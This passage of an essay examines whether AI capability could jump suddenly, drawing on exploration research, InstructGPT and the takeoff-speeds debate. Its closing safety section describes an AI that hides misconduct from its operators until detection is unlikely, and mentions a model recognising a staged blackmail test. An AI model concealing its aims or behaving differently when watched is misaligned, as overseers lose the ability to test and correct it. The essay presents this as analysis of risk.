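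In most of these games, random play soon earns a few points, so the game already provides the intermediate rewards that Montezuma's Revenge lacks. A bonus then adds little guidance and may draw the agent away from scoring. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compares several bonuses on the same modern agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, the count-based bonus from 2016 did as well as the newer ones, reaching about 5,000 points. On easy games, agents with a bonus could do worse than one that just acted at random now and then. The comparison left out some techniques that had helped random network distillation in the original experiments. Still, every method scored higher than its inventors had reported, mostly because the underlying agent was better.

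Curiosity bonuses did not become a standard part of reinforcement learning. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes count-based exploration as a principled approach but not the dominant one in practice.

### A better memory

The largest advance on Montezuma's Revenge came from a program that did not reward its agent for novelty. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) suggested in *First return, then explore* that earlier agents had failed because they forgot how to get back to promising places and because their random exploring led them astray on the way there. Their program, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It counts two screens as the same situation if they look alike when shrunk. The program picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that point, acts at random for a while, and adds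 any new situations to the archive. An agent later learns from the best sequences to play reliably without restoring the game.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, against a previous record of 11,618. When it was also given information about the game, such as the player's room and position, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

Without the added information, Go-Explore gained 32,173 points. Between the count-based bonus and Go-Explore, the record had risen by roughly 2,100 points a year. At that rate, the gain would have taken about 15 years, which AI Impacts would class as a moderate discontinuity. If the record had instead grown by a steady percentage each year, the gain would have taken about four years.

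A robotics experiment separated curiosity from memory more directly. A simulated arm with nine joints had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, earning a reward only for finishing. Go-Explore quickly found how to do this for all four shelves, two of which had latched doors. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent with a count-based bonus, using the same rule as Go-Explore for which situations counted as new. That agent never earned the task reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp the object reliably.

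Novelty still guides Go-Explore, since it saves whatever is new. The agent with the bonus also had an incentive to find new situations, but it lacked a dependable way to return to them and continue from there. An ape that became more curious might face a similar problem if it could not remember its discoveries or copy those of others.

### Training a model to follow instructions

Game-playing agents start with almost no skill, so a new reward has to build their ability as well as direct it. Language models are a better test of whether a new aim can bring out abilities a system already has. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained only to predict text. When researchers at the company asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. That is a reasonable prediction, since such a request might well come from a list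 of exercises.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model a new aim, which was to follow people's instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model on these. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

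Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On this measure, changing the model's aim helped more than making it 135 times larger. The extra training that gave the largest model its new aim used less than 2 percent as much computing power as its original training. OpenAI concluded that this extra training had mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. Scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation fell, as one would expect if the training redirected the model without making it more able in general.

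Before this training existed, skilled users got some of its benefit by putting a few examples of requests and good answers before their own request. GPT-3 would then continue the pattern. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, but to GPT-3 with such examples only about 71 percent of the time.

Preference is also a limited measure of ability. People can prefer a small model that answers the question to a large one that doesn't, even if the small model has far less knowledge. The 135-fold figure applies to everyday requests, where GPT-3's most obvious fault was failing to answer. The figure for hard mathematics problems would be very different.

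### Is this motivation?

"Aim" or "direction" is a safer word than "motivation" for what training changed in InstructGPT. An animal's motives operate all the time. A hungry ape looks for food without being asked, and will give up other things to get it. InstructGPT does nothing until a user types a request, and nothing in the experiment shows that it wants to help. The reward existed only during training, where it made some kinds of answer more likely.

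Yudkowsky's argument requires only a change of direction, which is roughly how InstructGPT differs from GPT-3. But a curious individual finds its own problems, and InstructGPT's training did nothing to encourage that. It only made the model more useful to people who already had questions.

### Do language models explore enough?

Psychologists and computer scientists often test exploration with a choice between slot machines. Suppose a player has 100 presses to divide among five buttons. One button pays out 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. The best button will pay nothing on its first press 40 percent of the time. If that happens, a player who always presses the button with the highest payout rate so far will never go back to the best one once another button has paid out. So a good player sometimes has to press a button that looks worse.

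In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave problems of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt encouraged exploration, asked it to reason step by step, and gave it a summary of each button's results so far. Without that help, it often settled on a button too early.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues examined why language models explore too little, using Google's Gemma 2 models. In one test, a model correctly worked out what a good exploration strategy required in 87 percent of its written explanations. But even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the option with the best record 58 percent of the time and the one its reasoning favoured only 21 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap, and an extra reward for trying each untested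 option made the models explore more and choose better. The gap looks like latent capability, because the models could work out a good choice without acting on it. All these models are now old, and newer ones may not share the fault.

In a 2025 paper on curiosity-driven exploration, Runpeng Dai and colleagues added two curiosity bonuses to the training of a reasoning model. One was larger when the model had assigned a low probability to its own answer, and the other when several estimates of how well it was doing disagreed. The bonuses raised scores on the AIME mathematics contest by about 3 percentage points compared with standard reinforcement learning.

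That gain is small compared with those on Montezuma's Revenge, probably because rewards were much less sparse. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of AIME problems before its reinforcement learning began. If all the problems were equally hard for it, a batch of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer 93 percent of the time. Learning to predict text had already made the model good enough to earn some rewards. Curiosity might matter more on problems so hard that every attempt fails, where this kind of training otherwise gives the model nothing to learn from.

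A capable system might also explore without any taste for novelty. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that the useful part of curiosity is "value of information", which a mind can estimate without enjoying discovery. Suppose one option always pays $10, and another pays $30 or nothing with equal chances. The second pays more on average, $15. If the mind could first find out what the second will pay, it would get $30 half the time and $10 otherwise, an average of $20. The information is worth the extra $5, and a good planner will seek it whenever it costs less than that.

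This weakens the case that an advanced AI without human-like curiosity must be missing something. But the calculation requires some idea of what there is to find. An agent that has never earned a point in Montezuma's Revenge has no basis for estimating the value of the key in the first room. Rewarding novelty is a crude substitute for such an estimate, and it should be most useful to a mind that knows little.

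### Ideas that nobody asked for

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks many human discoveries come from background thinking, which language models still lack. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), he asked why these models had not yet made a major breakthrough despite all they knew. That premise describes the models of the time, but his argument only partly depends on it. He suggested one reason was that a model's weights do not change after training, so it cannot learn from experience. The other was that a model thinks only when somebody gives it a task, whereas people go on thinking in the background and sometimes have ideas about things they had not considered for years.

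Gwern suggests imitating this with a loop that runs while the model is idle. A program picks two stored facts at random and asks the model to look for a connection that is not obvious. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the idea scores well, the program adds it to the store, where it can combine with other facts later. He expects this to work because judging an idea is easier than having one, just as it is easier to judge a pun than to think of one.

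The loop could become self-sustaining. In a store of *n* facts, each new idea can pair with *n* others. If a share *h* of all pairs leads to an idea worth keeping, each idea leads on average to

*k* = *h* × *n*

further ideas. If one pair in 2,000 is productive, *k* is 0.5 with 1,000 facts and 2 with 4,000, so a larger store could take the loop past the threshold of 1, as in a nuclear reactor. In practice, *h* might fall as the loop used up the easy combinations. Gwern cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which innovation can continue, or even explode, although people find the easiest ideas first.

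A weak critic could spoil the process. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to a valuable idea, and the critic accepts every valuable idea but also one in 100 of the worthless ones. Out of a million pairs, it will accept 100 valuable ideas and about 10,000 worthless ones. The store will then fill with worthless ideas, which will combine with each other. Gwern similarly asks whether ideas need outside review before the program saves them. The loop therefore depends on accurate self-monitoring as much as on a new aim.

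Gwern guesses that the background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he expects the main customers to be researchers and companies that want new training data. He also concedes that the inability to keep learning might by itself explain the lack of breakthroughs.

Gwern connects daydreaming with the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that are active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. He says other primates, and perhaps rats, also have this network. If so, this kind of background activity cannot by itself be what separated humans from apes, though people may use it differently.

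The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks the loop is a good idea and had been trying to build one himself, but found it hard. A 2026 website, *Daydream // Residue*, publishes the results of another version. Its program runs on a schedule, samples a collection of notes and saved material, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. Writing appears on the site only if it passes a separate evaluation, and most runs produce nothing. The site listed 18 entries in May 2026. Gwern predicted a low yield, but the site does not compare its entries with ideas from a model that was simply asked for some, so it is little evidence that the loop works.

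### Emotions as value functions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested a different missing part in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described a man who stopped feeling emotions after a brain injury. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that emotions may do for people what a value function does for an AI.

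A value function estimates the final reward a system can expect from its present position. Without one, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution before it receives a score, and that score then applies equally to every step. A value function can provide a signal before the attempt ends. For example, if a model's estimated chance of solving a problem falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after it tries an approach, it can learn from that drop immediately. In Sutskever's example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

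Value functions have long been part of reinforcement learning. Burda and colleagues' agents had two, one for points and one for novelty, and added them together. DeepSeek trained R1 without one. Patel cited DeepSeek's reason, that a half-finished solution is hard to judge because the model may still abandon a bad idea and recover. Sutskever replied that judging one might be difficult but was not beyond deep learning, and he expected value functions to come into use if they had not already.

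If he is right, a fairly simple addition could make a capable system much more effective, as the missing-gear hypothesis requires. He thinks emotions may be simple enough for people to map, and that their simplicity is why they still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in. But he also says that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, "just more slowly". He regards poor generalisation as the more fundamental fault. He compares current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

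The brain injury is also ambiguous evidence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview with Ilya Sutskever* takes the same case as a sign of the brain's robustness, because the man remained fine in many ways. Shallice and Burgess studied frontal lobe patients who had similar difficulties, but theirs looked like poor self-control. If an injury damages both emotion and self-control, we cannot tell from it which of the two mattered more.

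Emotions also don't explain the human leap very well. Sutskever says that we inherited most of our emotions from earlier mammals, with only slight changes in the human line, so chimpanzees should already have most of the benefit. He mentions social emotions as a possible exception, which would fit the evidence that human children are unusually interested in other people. He declined to describe his ideas for making machines generalise better, so outsiders cannot yet judge them.

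### How the 2008 prediction has fared

In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky predicted that if a change of motive caused the human leap in intelligence, AI would show no matching jump but would be more effective at early stages than human evolution suggests. The prediction about early stages looks right if we compare achievements alone. Sutskever says current models make mistakes that a 15-year-old would not, yet DeepSeek's R1 did better than 96 percent of human entrants in programming contests. Evolution produced nothing that could write a program until it produced full human intelligence. Christiano's argument about selection leads to the same expectation.

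But language models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which no ape had. Their early success may be due more to that writing than to their aims, and the writing would have helped them whichever of the two candidates was the final change in humans. Game-playing agents are a fairer comparison because they started without such knowledge, and they were not especially effective. Burda and colleagues' agents took nearly two billion frames, over a year of continuous play, to beat an average person at Montezuma's Revenge.

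The prediction of no jump assumed that developers could aim a system well from the start, but they did not do so with GPT-3. They trained it to predict text, which was easy to specify and taught it a great deal, and they took nearly two more years to produce InstructGPT. Raters found InstructGPT much better, although its underlying ability had improved little or not at all. The game Montezuma's Revenge is a similar case on a smaller scale. Researchers always wanted agents to finish the level but had to discover which rewards would teach them to do it.

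Sutskever suspects that developers are still training models for the wrong goal. He thinks they often design reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on tests but have affected the economy less than those scores suggest. If he is right, current systems have some latent ability.

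## Would AI developers come upon such a change suddenly?

If developers are training AI for the wrong goal, correcting the mistake could make it much more capable all at once. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that such surprises should be rare, because developers judge their systems by how useful they are and so should notice early whatever makes them more useful.

### What evolution was selecting for

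His argument starts with chimpanzees, whose ancestors were selected for surviving and raising young, and hardly at all for inventing things or passing on techniques. A simple change that would have made them much better at technology could therefore have been possible for millions of years without spreading. Selection does not favour a skill because it will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, however much the group gains. When conditions changed and these skills began to improve survival and reproduction, selection could start to favour them quite abruptly.

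A feature that people want tends to improve steadily, because many people are looking for the next small gain, while features that nobody is trying to improve often change suddenly. Developers want AI to be useful, so they will probably find a weaker version of any valuable part first and use it while they improve it. Christiano concludes that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI will come first and will itself transform the world.

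As a test of his view, Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

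Christiano also pointed out that the human example can provide only limited evidence for thresholds. Suppose we give his story about evolution a 25 percent chance of being true, and that, if true, it would produce a human-like jump even in a world where intelligence normally improves smoothly. The jump then had at least a 25 percent chance of appearing in a smooth world and at most a 100 percent chance in a world full of thresholds, so seeing it should multiply the odds of thresholds by at most four. Someone who initially gave thresholds a 10 percent chance should end no higher than 31 percent.

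### Would developers overlook it too?

Richard Ngo accepts that evolution may have missed something simple, but thinks developers could miss such things too. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he suspects that nobody who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Such oversights may be more likely with modern networks, because training determines nearly all of their details and nobody understands those details well. Researchers' intuitions about the whole system therefore have little connection to what makes it work. If ideas and computing power are complements, a late discovery also has a larger effect, because more hardware is available to use it.

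Ngo also worries that developers may know what they want and still not train for it. Training needs a goal that a computer can measure, so they may settle for whatever is easy to measure and hope the resulting skills carry over. His example is GPT-3, and the later success of InstructGPT supports him. Christiano grants that individual systems can suddenly start to improve at something, but says the field as a whole does not behave this way. Even so, the field took about two years to correct GPT-3's training goal.

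Ngo roughly estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. One commenter reasoned that Christiano's argument requires both to be true. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 15 percent, which leaves 85 percent for Yudkowsky's argument.

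Ngo drew a much weaker conclusion and moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. This was because he was replying to a reply about one piece of evidence for a larger claim, and at each level he was less sure that the discussion was still about the right thing.

Other commenters thought the first question supported the opposite conclusion. If a simple change could turn a chimpanzee into a creature with culture, a simple change might do something similar for a neural network, which would support Yudkowsky's view. One added that simple changes obviously existed, since humans evolved. Ngo explained that he meant changes that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce.

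The dispute is about whether cultural skills would have helped an otherwise ordinary ape, or only one whose other abilities were almost human. Ngo imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. He thought Christiano would expect them to advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo himself leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

His main critic thought it misleading to call the change an evolutionary oversight. The critic imagined a student who studies physics for years and then picks up abstract algebra very quickly. On a graph of algebra skill this looks like a sudden leap, but the student had been trying to learn something else until then.

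*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that a sudden rise in human ability would show that such jumps are possible, even if evolution was not aiming at intelligence. The essay treats ability as height in a landscape where each small change of design is a short step, so a walker can gain height suddenly only at a cliff. Developers who always climb in the steepest direction should be more likely to find a cliff than a walker who wanders. The essay also doubts that developers aim at intelligence itself, since they have mostly trained systems on narrow substitutes for it.

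A commenter answered that evolution may have gone for ages with little gain in general intelligence and then begun to increase it steadily. That steady increase would look sudden compared with everything before it. The record of skulls and tools fits a gradual increase better than a sudden jump.

### Most of the parts, little of the effect

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay passage by passage, in a discussion they later published. He agreed that weaker versions of powerful AI will exist, but denied that their effects must be nearly as large. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not achieve 95 percent as much, and pointed out that chimpanzees had not got a tenth of the way to the moon. He said AlphaGo added little to earlier AI methods but still broke the trend in Go. He could think of no earlier company with 95 percent of Amazon's ideas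 and a tenth of its value.

These examples show that a small difference in design can make a large difference in results. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose famous successes, and in business the winner often takes most of the market for reasons unrelated to the quality of its ideas.

Yudkowsky also offered a more direct argument from human evolution. Natural selection adds few genes at a time, and it shaped our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. The same brains later coped with metallurgy and nuclear physics, which nobody had been selected for. He infers that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind can extend its reach to many new fields at once. This history is evidence that the same brain can serve many purposes, but people took thousands of years to develop those fields. Yudkowsky accepts that much of the later progress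 came from new ways of thinking that needed no change to the brain.

He conceded that AI should follow a somewhat different path if developers aim for generality. GPT-3 already covered more subjects than an animal with comparably simple machinery could. But he called this breadth shallow and thought a deeper general ability might still emerge.

Yudkowsky also rejected the economic test. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if trials and approvals take up the rest of the time. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI could get round such obstacles, and then he expected the world to end abruptly. If he is right about the obstacles, we could learn little from slow economic growth about how close AI is to a threshold.

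### What people learn and what dies with them

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. He makes his argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), whose title uses Nate Soares's name for a sudden burst of general ability that outruns the methods keeping an AI safe. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only slight genetic changes pass from one generation to the next. Human culture let some of the learning survive.

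Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Individual brains could have improved smoothly, with a jump only when their learning began to accumulate across generations.

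A developer who copied evolution would train billions of networks, delete each one, and keep only a small adjustment to the starting design. Real developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. They do train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that computing power grows so fast from one model to the next that reusing the old work would add little. If each model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of what the latest model uses, so perfect reuse would add about 11 percent.

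The comparison with AI is more convincing than the historical account. Death never erased everything animals had learned, because young apes watch their elders and young beavers inherit dams. Our ancestors may already have been able to pass on more than they did, and may have started doing so when fire, larger groups or something else made it worthwhile. They may also have needed one particular invention, such as symbolic language, to use a capacity they already had. A jump is more likely if they had to find one specific invention than if that capacity widened gradually.

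Pope's argument requires that we understand what caused the human jump and know that AI lacks that cause. Nobody understands the jump that well, so his title is too strong. But this ignorance doesn't help anyone who cites the human jump as evidence for one in AI.

Developers also haven't fully eliminated the kind of loss Pope describes. They keep most of what a model learns in training, but what it learns from users usually disappears when the conversation ends.

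### Memory and continual learning

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning, problems humans never had, may be holding AI back, and that something might "click" once developers fix these problems.

The earlier formula for a group's stock of knowledge, *D* / *L*, shows how much this might matter. If a system forgets everything it has learned on the job before its next working session, it never has more than one session's worth of experience. If it forgets half, its knowledge levels off at two sessions' worth. If it forgets a tenth, the limit is ten sessions' worth, and if it forgets a hundredth, 100. The limit rises steeply as the loss approaches zero, but it doesn't jump.

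AI could gain more from this than a person could, because many copies of a system can share what each has learned. With 10,000 copies working eight hours a day, a company would collect 80,000 hours of experience daily, or about 40 working years. If it could build even 1 percent of that into the weights, every copy would gain nearly five months' experience a day. Pope considers a similar case, in which AI systems seek out training data that will make them more capable, and thinks it could cause a fast takeoff, though a less abrupt one than humanity's.

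Better memory would cause a sudden jump only if partial versions of it were nearly worthless, and they are not. AI products already save notes, search old conversations and take in long documents. Users can explain a task again, and developers can retrain a model every few months. Each of these provides some of the benefit of a better memory.

Notes may be a poor substitute for practice, however. People can't learn to ride a bicycle from written advice alone, and some of what a system learns on the job may be equally hard to write down. To keep such skills, the system would have to change its weights, which can damage what it already knows. Suppose a trained model starts with 1,000 units of knowledge and gains one each session. If updating the weights also erases 0.2 percent of what it knows, it loses two units in the first session and would eventually sink to 500. At 0.05 percent, it would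 eventually rise to 2,000. Developers would leave this kind of learning switched off until the loss fell below 0.1 percent.

Crossing that threshold would bring little immediate benefit. At a loss of 0.09 percent, the first session adds only a tenth of a unit, and knowledge eventually levels off at about 1,111 units. A jump would require the loss to fall a long way at once.

The supplement lists other possible final changes. Making a model three or four times larger might be enough, since human brains are about that much larger than chimpanzees'. The supplement also estimates that model size grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That is five successive fourfold increases. Another possibility is an AI that can build smarter AI. The table applies three of the conditions for a jump to these candidates and to Sutskever's value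 function.

| Candidate | Are partial versions useful? | Are developers working on it? | What can stand in for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Yes | Yes | Notes, search, reminders from users |
| Learning on the job | Only once gains exceed the damage | Yes | Regular retraining |
| Value function | Probably | Yes | Longer training |
| Larger model | Yes | Yes | More computing power for each answer |
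| Ability to do AI research | Yes | Yes | Human researchers |
| An idea nobody has had | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Developers are unlikely to neglect a change as well known as self-modelling or curiosity, though it may still be hard to build. A surprise is therefore most likely to come from something nobody can describe, and the only evidence about that is how often other technologies have produced such surprises.

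### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts at first described the base rate of large technological jumps as "extremely low", having verified only about five, but it found more in later case studies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that 12 of the 38 trends studied contained at least one large, clear discontinuity, and that 20 did when smaller and less certain ones were included. Katja Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that they were rare, but her team then found several where it had not been looking for them.

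Her figures suggest two very different probabilities for AI. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump in any year, which gives about 2 percent over 20 years. But such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Many of the trends progressed slowly for centuries, so the yearly figure probably understates the risk in a fast-moving field. If reaching human-level ability is like any other stretch of progress, the chance that a large jump will cover it is closer to 14 percent.

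Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the team mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of these 12 might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 percent of the technologies.

Discontinuities were also more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 per trend, than in everything else, which averaged 0.7. General intelligence is not a minor feature of an AI, so the lower figure seems more relevant. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial discontinuities. Progress in chess was so smooth that being four years ahead of the trend stood out, and the famous AlexNet image recognition network of 2012 was only a few years ahead.

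Some of the largest jumps in one quality came when a technology crossed a threshold in another. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted a similar jump with intercontinental missiles by following the speed of rockets before any could cross the ocean. The same approach might give warning of a jump in AI, if people knew which components to measure.

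Jumps also tended to come at the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models fit this pattern, with a small initial jump and faster improvement afterwards.

All such counts depend on what people choose to measure. In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person objected to explaining the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons by physics alone, because engineers first had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium. Another replied that people can make history fit any story by choosing the right measure and period.

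### A few large ideas

Language models provide a closer test, because researchers can retrain them with old methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

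They first trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. Most components reduced the required computing power by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the main type of language network before transformers, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

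They then trained networks of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power. The table extends that trend to the training budgets of 2023. The savings multiply, so the last column gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Reduction in computing power needed | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72 percent |
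| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
| Other improvements in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |

The total is about 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. They don't explain all of Ho and colleagues' larger estimate, and think better data or many small improvements might account for the rest.

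The transformer was a large step in methods but a much smaller one in what developers could build. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, the year it appeared. The smaller improvements in the table together gave a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. At that rate, a 77-fold gain would take 50 years, which makes the transformer a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. But the compute used to train notable models was also growing 4.1-fold a year, so developers would have reached the same performance with the old methods about three years later.

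By the same calculation, reasoning models made only a modest difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, or about a year and a half of growth in budgets. That is close to the highest of the earlier estimates from Epoch AI's index.

The balance of model size and data is a good example of the oversights Ngo had in mind. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computing power into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow together. The correction was simple, and researchers had missed it partly because their experiments were small. Yet it helped less than one year of growth in budgets did, and it's unclear how many developers had followed the old advice.

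The growing advantage of transformers is a problem for Christiano's argument. Early, weak versions of an important idea may go unrecognised because small experiments show little benefit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. Developers who abandoned such an idea after a small test might not return to it until they had far more computing power, when the gain would be large.

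These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the transformer as a modest technical improvement that made AI much more useful, but if the extrapolation is right, the improvement was modest only in small models.

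### What a jump would mean for safety

A sudden change would leave less time to align AI, or get it to do what people intend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones instead of guessing what those will be like. AI Impacts adds that with a discontinuity, one group could more easily gain a decisive advantage, and a single decision to release a system could matter enormously.

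Speed matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be fatal whether it came quickly or slowly, so thresholds mainly affect how early people must act.

Soares's sharp left turn raises the separate problem that safety results from before a jump might not hold after it. He worries that an AI's abilities will extend to new situations further than its alignment does. Methods that worked before the jump would then fail just as the system became dangerous.

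Behaviour can also change abruptly when ability does not. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It may do nothing wrong because it expects to be caught, and the operators may take this for good character. With invented numbers, suppose the AI values success at 1 and counts being caught as a loss of 99. If it can escape detection with probability *p*, acting pays only when

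*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 99

which means that *p* must be above 0.99. As *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.98, tests find no misconduct at all. They would find none in a well-meaning system either, so the results cannot tell the two apart.

This assumes that the AI has a harmful aim and accurately judges its chances of success. A less careful system would probably misjudge its chances and get caught, which would give developers some warning. Testers can also try to make a system believe that nobody is watching, though it may realize it is being tested, as Claude did in the staged blackmail test.

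Pope expects alignment methods to carry over fairly well. He thinks humans became so versatile because science kept enlarging what each generation could learn from, not because of a slight change to the brain. An AI's abilities should likewise broaden only as its training data does, which developers can see happening. He names two possible causes of a fast takeoff: AI that contributes to AI research and AI that seeks out its own training data. Early versions of both exist, so researchers can test how they affect alignment. His confidence depends on the next large change being one of these, because researchers could not test in advance an idea that nobody has had.

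Some AI systems are safe only because they cannot do something dangerous, such as plan a complicated attack. A sudden jump in ability would end that protection at once. Existing evidence that a system refuses to help with attacks might still hold, although the system would then face choices that nobody had tested.

The two original candidates also differ in how much warning developers would get. If a change only directs ability that a system already has, evaluators can look for that ability by giving a copy some extra training. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little compute, so somebody could have tried it much earlier. Such training is much less likely to reveal what a system could do with a part it does not yet have.
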